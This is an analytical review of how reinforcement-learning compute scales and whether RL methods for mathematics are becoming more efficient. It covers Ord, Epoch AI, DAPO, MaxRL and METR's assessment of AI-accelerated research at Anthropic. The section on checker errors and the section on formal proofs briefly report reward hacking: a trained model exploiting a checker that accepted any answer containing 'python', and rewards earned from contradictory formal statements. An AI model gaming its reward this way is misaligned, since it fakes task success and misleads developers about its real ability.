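Ord also uses OpenAI's published results to estimate the return on reinforcement learning compute. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of AIME scores. One showed that using 100 times more compute to answer the questions (inference) raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The other showed that using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

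A later OpenAI chart, which covers both o1 and its successor o3, fits this estimate. The AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord also finds that o3, which had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

Developers could afford these increases because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.01. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by 9%, from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold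 increase would multiply the total cost by roughly half a million.

Ord calculates that this second million-fold increase would improve performance by about one GPT generation, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It would require five new data centers for every chip in the data center xAI used for Grok 4. However, the calculation combines several rough estimates. It assumes that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, and that matching this requires a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. An error in either assumption would greatly change the result.

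### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that many gains from reinforcement learning require longer answers, but treats the figure of 10,000 with caution because it comes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training budget.

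Epoch AI's main objection is that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the pass rate rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, reinforcement learning compute would need to grow only 100-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so this calculation illustrates what a better algorithm might do and is not an estimate of the current return.

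Ord's cost calculation in effect holds the methods fixed. If better methods made reinforcement learning ten times more efficient, a developer could get the benefit of ten times the compute without using any more. That would weaken the argument about rising costs, but progress would then depend on further improvements in methods. Even with the doubled slope, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, starting from the point where the two stages use equal amounts, would multiply total training compute by about 50.

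The higher cost of longer answers may also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

Another reply to Ord is that pre-training can improve through better methods and data even if growth in its compute has stalled, as he claimed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict unseen computer code. The logarithm of perplexity, which falls as predictions improve, fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. When reinforcement learning becomes expensive, developers may therefore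 have more ways to improve their models than Ord expected.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Scout's higher ceiling fits this view, since reinforcement learning achieved more with a stronger starting model. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also notes that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. An efficiency estimate based only on this loss would therefore miss the gain from reinforcement learning.

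### How far developers could scale it

*How far can reasoning models scale*, a May 2025 article from Epoch AI, mainly predicted that growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon slow. o3 had used 10 times as much of this compute as o1 and appeared four months later. Growth at that pace would multiply compute 1,000-fold in a year and quickly use up the largest available training budgets. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI then estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

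The article also mentions limits other than chips. Developers need many hard problems with checkable answers, and they may have to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. If much of the progress comes from better data or algorithms, it could continue after compute growth slows.

The starting point was hard to estimate. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pre-training. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero, a related model, took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues calculate as 3.75% of the pre-training hours. If the chips ran at 5% to 20% of their peak speed, those 100,000 hours amount to 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1% to 2% of the compute for pre-training. R1-Zero and R1 are different models, but a gap this large suggests Epoch AI's estimate was too high.

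GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 partly because early reinforcement learning needed little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total about ninefold.

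OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, experimental compute and training data. A delay would have hurt OpenAI against its competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because post-training would soon be so large that expanding it would require a larger total budget.

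Training runs at some companies still appear to be fairly small. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### The share of compute in 2026

Reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of some developers' training compute. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes AI companies as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning, though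 pre-training also continues to improve.

These examples do not establish a typical share for the industry. Olmo 3 is much better documented, and its share was far lower. The final post-training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours, nearly all for reinforcement learning. The base model took 1.12 million, so post-training was 8% of the combined total. Morrison and colleagues also counted experiments and failed runs, which made up more than 90% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Including this work across all versions of Olmo 3 raises the share of reinforcement learning to about 17%.

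The share for the final model is much smaller when measured in FLOP. Its updates processed 18.7 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 8N rule if nearly all the rollouts went into updates. This is less than 1% of the pre-training FLOP at the chip speeds Epoch AI assumes for pre-training. Reinforcement learning can therefore use a noticeable part of a developer's chip time but hardly affect the usual estimates of training compute.

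The cost already limits who can study frontier methods. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares this to pre-training at the start of 2023, when the necessary resources were moving out of reach for most researchers.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning probably also depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits between pre-training and reinforcement learning in small models trained on chess. For a model with 20 million parameters, the reinforcement learning share that gave the best single-attempt success rate rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. When the model had 16 attempts, more pre-training was sometimes a better use of the same compute.

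## Whether efficiency gains can be expected in reinforcement learning on mathematics

As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, better methods for that stage save a larger share of the total. Mathematics is a promising place to look for such methods because a program can check an answer with very little compute. New methods also often leave simple improvements to find, and DeepSeek popularized GRPO with automatic checking only in January 2025, when it published R1. But the first gains may be large only because the first methods were poor, in which case a few months of fast progress would be a poor basis for predicting progress in later years.

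### Checkable answers and a supply of problems

*DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how developers can prepare problems for automatic checking. The team built a collection of 17,000 problems by taking competition problems from the web and having a language model rewrite them so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer is 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version states the form k − m√n and the solver must find k + m + n, so the checker only has to recognize 19.

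Without this kind of preparation, checkers make more mistakes than one might expect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. For example, a simple checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

Fixing these errors would save little compute. If errors are random, a simplified analysis predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to

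J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

One checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.896, so a perfect checker would make learning about 1.12 times as fast.

Errors that the model can learn to exploit are much more harmful. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The trained model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound.

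### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg plotted benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, fitted an S-shaped curve, and found the point where it reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. The gains were also around tenfold on two mathematics tests, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of the AIME. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute used for GPT-4o.

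Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Ho and Berg separated the effect of reasoning training from that of extended thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The total gain was again around tenfold, with estimates from 1 to 100, and training and extended thinking each contributed a factor of about 3.2. The figure for training may be too high, because even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

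A more basic weakness of the comparison is that, as Ho and Berg note, there may not be enough text for the huge pre-training runs their curve implies.

### A jump or a continuing rate

The tenfold gain compares models before and after developers introduced a new kind of training, so it could be a one-time jump. Ho and Berg expected high returns for at least another year, partly because researchers had probably missed easy improvements and partly because developers could still use much more compute. Only the first reason implies an efficiency gain.

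Eli Lifland estimated that efficiency improved by more than 10 times a year for mathematics and coding, compared with 3 to 10 times for GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. He compared Qwen models released over about seven months and converted the result to a yearly rate. A 3.8-fold gain in seven months is equivalent to a tenfold gain in a year.

But Lifland's comparisons stopped at Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, just as reasoning models were appearing. They measure how quickly models improved at mathematics through all kinds of training combined, and much of that improvement probably came from better data. Lifland gave the mathematics and coding results little weight in his overall estimate.

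Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some evidence that efficiency gains are continuing. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and those three mostly covered mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A one-time jump would raise scores without making later progress faster, so a lasting acceleration suggests that something kept improving.

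That something may have been compute, as developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning in the same period. Mathematical ability has continued to improve since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 166 on the general index and 164 for software engineering. But identifying an efficiency gain would also require figures for the compute used to achieve these scores.

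### Choosing problems that produce a learning signal

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. Suppose that it makes k attempts and each has probability p of success. The share of groups that contain both a correct and a wrong attempt, and therefore produce a learning signal, is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
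|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time gives no signal in 66% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 50%, this happens in less than 1% of groups. Moving from the harder problems to the easier ones would nearly triple the share of groups that give a signal.

The saving in compute depends on how the developer finds suitable problems. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which generates attempts, discards groups without a signal, and continues until the batch is full. By the usual rule, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. At a 5% success rate, the costs per useful token are:

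| Method | FLOP per parameter for each useful token |
|---|---|
| Train on every group | 23.8 |
| Generate every group, then discard those without a signal | 11.9 |
| Choose problems with a 50% success rate in advance | 8.1 |

Discarding groups halves the FLOP but still requires the same number of attempts. Because generating them takes most of the time, GPU-hours would fall by less than half. Predicting which problems will be useful avoids generating attempts that would be discarded, but which problems are useful changes as the model improves.

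*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) tested these options on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Choosing problems at random gave an average score of 46.5% on five mathematics tests after 150,000 attempts. A method that predicts which problems will be useful reached 53.1% with the same number of attempts, while dynamic sampling reached 54.0% with 630,000. The runs were small enough for a single GPU, so they are only modest evidence about larger models.

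The savings from this kind of selection are limited. If problems already have a success rate of 20%, raising the share of useful groups from 83% to 99% gives only 1.2 times as many. Developers also can't keep avoiding hard problems, since those are the ones they want the model to learn to solve.

Making more attempts at each problem can help with hard problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model, dataset size and problem difficulty. A method that works best with many attempts could therefore look inefficient in a small test. In late 2026, developers were still using repeated attempts to sort problems. *ReSI-Math* (2026), for example, uses 16 attempts to classify each problem as all-fail, mixed or all-pass.

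### DAPO and DeepSeek's earlier recipe

*DAPO* provides an unusually direct comparison because its team started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, that DeepSeek had used to test its own recipe. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. *DAPO* scored 50% after half as many training steps. Its team added one change at a time to ordinary GRPO:

| Training method | Purpose of the change | AIME 2024 score |
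|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | – | 30% |
| + Overlong filtering | Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-higher | Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38% |
| + Soft overlong punishment | Penalize attempts gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| + Token-level loss | Give long attempts their full weight | 42% |
| + Dynamic sampling | Replace groups that have no learning signal | 50% |

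*DAPO*'s clip-higher change raised the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one round of updates from the usual 20% to 28%, which kept the model's attempts more varied. The 20% limit stops a token with a probability of 1% from rising above 1.2% in one round, but hardly restricts a token that already has a probability of 90%, so rare ideas spread slowly.

However, halving the number of steps does not necessarily halve the compute. *DAPO* uses 8,192 attempts in each step, plus the ones dynamic sampling discards, and the comparison does not show how many DeepSeek used. The test has only 30 questions, so a 3-point lead amounts to less than one question.

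The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The result in *DAPO* is slightly better than DeepSeek's, but 20 points better than its own team's first attempt at GRPO. Much of that difference may come from working out details that DeepSeek left out of its paper.

### Simpler training and compute-matched comparisons

Later recipes added many more techniques, but not all were necessary. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small DeepSeek model with nearly ordinary GRPO, fixed settings and the clip-higher change. They compared it with ProRL-V2, which had trained the same starting model in nine stages with changing settings.

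| Recipe | Date | Average score on nine mathematics tests | Estimated maximum tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 37.7% | – |
| ProRL-V2 | August 2025 | 53.1% | 280 billion |
| JustRL | November 2025 | 54.9% | 140 billion |

He and colleagues conclude that their recipe, JustRL, used half as much compute as ProRL-V2. They get the factor of two by assuming that ProRL-V2 had to discard half its groups. If it discarded none, the two budgets would be about equal. The researchers also assume that every attempt reached the maximum length, but JustRL's attempts soon settled at around 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, less than a third of the limit.

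The yearly rate depends heavily on this assumption. A twofold saving in three months amounts to 16-fold a year, but if the budgets were equal, there was almost no gain. By the same calculation, *DAPO*'s twofold saving in steps over two months would amount to 64-fold a year.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Its method, MaxRL, changes one line of the GRPO calculation. It divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This changes how much weight each problem gets in training:

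| Success rate | Weight in GRPO | Weight in MaxRL with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | About 11 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 4.6 | About 1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves, while MaxRL gives more weight to the hard ones. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained with each method on the same set of about 50,000 mathematics problems, with the same number of attempts per problem and the same number of steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four tests.

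The paper's headline gain of up to 20 times is a saving in inference compute when the finished model makes repeated attempts. If a perfect checker selects a correct attempt, the MaxRL model needs 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO model to do equally well. This does not show a 20-fold saving in training compute.

The clearest training result comes from a tiny model that solved mazes. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128, which implies a more than eightfold reduction in attempts. But another small model, trained on a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems, learned more slowly with MaxRL at first. GRPO was still ahead after 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

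Other 2026 papers also use stricter comparisons. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) changes only the reward, keeping the starting model, data and compute budget fixed. It reports statistically significant improvements across 10 runs, on tests that include the 2026 AIME. The AIME problems appeared after Alibaba released the Qwen3 starting models, so the models could not have memorized them during pre-training.

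*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) gives ordinary GRPO the same number of attempts as its new method, an average of 22 per problem. It also tries three settings for each baseline it reproduces, because results can vary considerably between training runs. Without these precautions, a new method can appear better simply because it had more compute or more careful tuning.

These improvements may not carry over to every setup. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GRPO, DAPO and another variant when training adjusted only a small set of parameters.

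### Gains that shrink under re-evaluation

Small tests and differences in evaluation can make it look as if models have improved. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many published models with the same software and chips. They ran each model on the AIME tests ten times because random variation in a model's answers can change its score by several questions. Even moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

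Most of the reinforcement learning gains they checked on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were small or disappeared:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
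| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The scores are percentages, and the ranges are standard deviations between runs. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Only DeepScaleR showed clear improvements across tests.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model without earlier reasoning training. In one case, it raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The same training raised the model's score on the newer 2025 AIME only from 8.7% to 8.8%. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, was an exception because it beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, scoring 83.9% on MATH-500 compared with 77.1%.

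These results are good evidence against taking published gains at face value, but they do not show that reinforcement learning fails on models that have already learned to reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested early recipes, and later work trained for longer. JustRL used the same starting model as the recipes in the table and raised its 2025 AIME score from 22.4% to 38.8%, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. The JustRL paper also reports a score of 28.7% for DeepScaleR on that test, close to the 30.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found, so JustRL's larger improvement is unlikely to come only from an easier evaluation.

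### Random rewards and the starting model

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement could therefore occur without any information about which answers were right, which raises doubts about what the training teaches.

One possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen similar problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar. Another is that the clipping rule in GRPO strengthens the model's existing behaviors, even when the rewards are random.

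Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that neither explanation is enough. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They trained two saved versions of the open model OLMo 2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The first version was saved at the end of ordinary pre-training, and the second after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. When both learned from the first version's attempts, the first version's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and the second's by 4.5. In its best run, the second version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%.

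Random rewards produced only small gains on average, so the best runs overstate how reliably random rewards work. But starting models also differed in how much they improved with normal rewards. Two versions of OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

A starting model's score is therefore a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning will improve it. If a company changes its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning recipe at the same time, a faster rise in mathematics scores may come mostly from the data. A recipe tested only on Qwen models may also work much less well on other models.

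### Whether training adds ability

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what the original model can already do. Like Cheng and colleagues, they found that the trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new patterns from its teacher.

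For example, a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. But ProRL argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and that much longer runs can find solutions the original model misses however many attempts it makes.

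ProRL's first version trained for 2,450 steps, and its second added 1,000. The average mathematics score rose from 37.7% to 53.1%, which shows that long training can keep raising performance on a single attempt. This does not settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues accept that training improves single-attempt performance.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink at one stage of training and expand at another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities.

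The MaxRL results are more specific evidence that the method matters. When given many attempts at each problem, models trained with GRPO did worse than their starting models, as Yue and colleagues would expect. MaxRL did better than both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight combinations of model and test. At least some of the loss that researchers had attributed to reinforcement learning in general therefore came from how GRPO weights problems.

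This dispute bears mainly on how long efficiency gains can continue. Even if training only makes existing solutions more likely, a method that does so with less compute is still an improvement. But if the starting model limits what training can reach, further progress will eventually require a better starting model. If reinforcement learning can also discover new solutions, better methods could keep raising that limit without one.

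### Formal proofs

If only the final answer is checked, a model can be rewarded for reaching it through faulty reasoning. Formal proofs remove this weakness. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every step has to follow from the previous ones. Developers can therefore reward a model for the whole argument and use problems that ask for a proof rather than a numerical answer.

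However, the checker only confirms that the proof matches the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, for example, any conclusion follows and the model can earn a reward without solving anything. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements and statements that nobody could prove. In another study, a system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

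Difficult proofs also worsen the shortage of learning signals. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Methods such as MaxRL could help by giving more weight to rare successes, and a reliable proof checker would make it practical to generate many attempts and keep the one that works. But the comparisons between MaxRL and GRPO on mathematics used problems with final answers, so they cannot show how much training compute MaxRL would save on formal proofs. The comparisons of *DAPO* and JustRL cannot show this either.

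### An experiment that could establish a rate

Further efficiency gains in reinforcement learning on mathematics are likely, but the evidence does not yet support a yearly rate. Ho and Berg's results suggest that reasoning training brought about a threefold efficiency gain, and newer methods have improved results under the same budget. There is no good basis for multiplying these gains together or assuming that similar ones will arrive every year. Comparisons between recipes from different dates cover only a few months and do not measure compute well enough to establish a trend.

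A useful experiment would take recipes from early 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and 2026, and use each to train the same two starting models from different families. Every recipe would use the same problems and checker and get the same amount of tuning. Researchers would repeat each run at least three times. Recording performance throughout each run would show whether the newer recipes' advantage grows or shrinks with compute.

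To measure efficiency gains in reinforcement learning on mathematics, researchers would need to count all the compute, including discarded attempts and any model that grades answers. Wilhelm's comparisons, which keep total reinforcement learning compute roughly fixed, are a useful example. The tests should use problems written after the starting models finished pre-training, with the same limit on answer length. Researchers could then calculate the efficiency gain at success rates that both old and new training recipes reach, and separately report any change in the highest success rate achievable. A second set of runs could replace the old problems with newer ones to measure the contribution of data, and a third could use formal proofs.

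This would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Each JustRL run used 32 GPUs for about 15 days, or 11,520 GPU-hours. Testing four recipes on two starting models, three times each, would require 24 runs, or about 276,000 GPU-hours if each took as long. That is less than the 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for their study of reinforcement learning. The results would still come from small models, so a company would have to repeat a few of the comparisons at a larger scale before applying the rate to its best models.

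## Whether AI-assisted research is raising the rate

People did nearly all the research that produced the efficiency gains measured so far, and most of the data end in 2025. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. If this has made their researchers much more productive, the current yearly gain could be larger than any average over past years. The strongest evidence on this comes from one company, which has kept most of it secret.

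### A faster trend in benchmark scores

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fourteen points is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The timing suggests that a new kind of training caused this change, because AI could contribute little to research in 2024. Epoch AI also describes the rise since then as linear. If AI had been speeding up research more and more over those two years, the line should have curved upward.

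An increase from 6 to 14 points also doesn't mean that efficiency gains became 2.3 times faster, because index points measure benchmark performance and not compute. Converting them requires the number of points, P, that a developer gains from ten times more training compute with the same methods. Then

yearly efficiency gain = 10^(points per year / P) / yearly growth in training compute

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year:

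| Points from ten times more compute (P) | Efficiency gain at 6 points a year | Efficiency gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4× | 20× |
| 10 | 0.8× | 5× |
| 14 | 0.5× | 2× |

A gain below 1 would mean that methods got worse. If they didn't, and compute for non-reasoning models grew fivefold a year, P is at most 8.6, and the newer trend would imply a gain of at least 8.5 times a year. But compute may have grown more slowly, and the formula counts everything reasoning models gain from writing longer answers as an improvement in training methods. A sound conversion would need models of several sizes, trained with the same recipe, including its reinforcement learning, and tested with the same compute per answer.

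### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

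Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would have been the most direct evidence yet of the yearly efficiency gain at a leading company.

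The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capability index, called AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

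When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. This could explain why METR found a speed-up while Epoch AI's public trend still looks like a straight line. It also means outsiders can't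 check the result by testing the models themselves.

### What a doubled pace would imply for efficiency

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute kept growing at its old rate, better methods must account for all of the extra progress, so their contribution must more than double for the total rate of progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their contribution would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

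The implied yearly efficiency gain depends on the earlier one. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year throughout and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If efficiency used to grow by a factor of g a year and the index now rises s times as fast, efficiency now grows by a factor of (5g)^s / 5 a year.

| Pace compared with before (s) | New gain if the old one was 3× a year | New gain if the old one was 10× a year |
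|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9× | 15× |
| 1.4 | 8.9× | 48× |
| 1.9 | 34× | 340× |
| 2.8 | 390× | 11,000× |

The largest figures are not believable as savings in training compute. The conversion probably fails somewhere, for instance because Anthropic's newer data resemble the benchmarks more closely or because newer models spend more compute on each answer. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. The smaller figures are easier to accept. Even a 1.4-fold increase in pace would turn a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one, close to Anson Ho's guess of ten.

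### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for the 80% figure were redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and METR's statement about training compute does not cover these experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

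software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made research labor three times as productive and compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would be 3^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast. But a company whose researchers can test three times as many ideas has good reason to give them three times as much compute. Progress would then be 3^0.55 × 3^0.45, or three, times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

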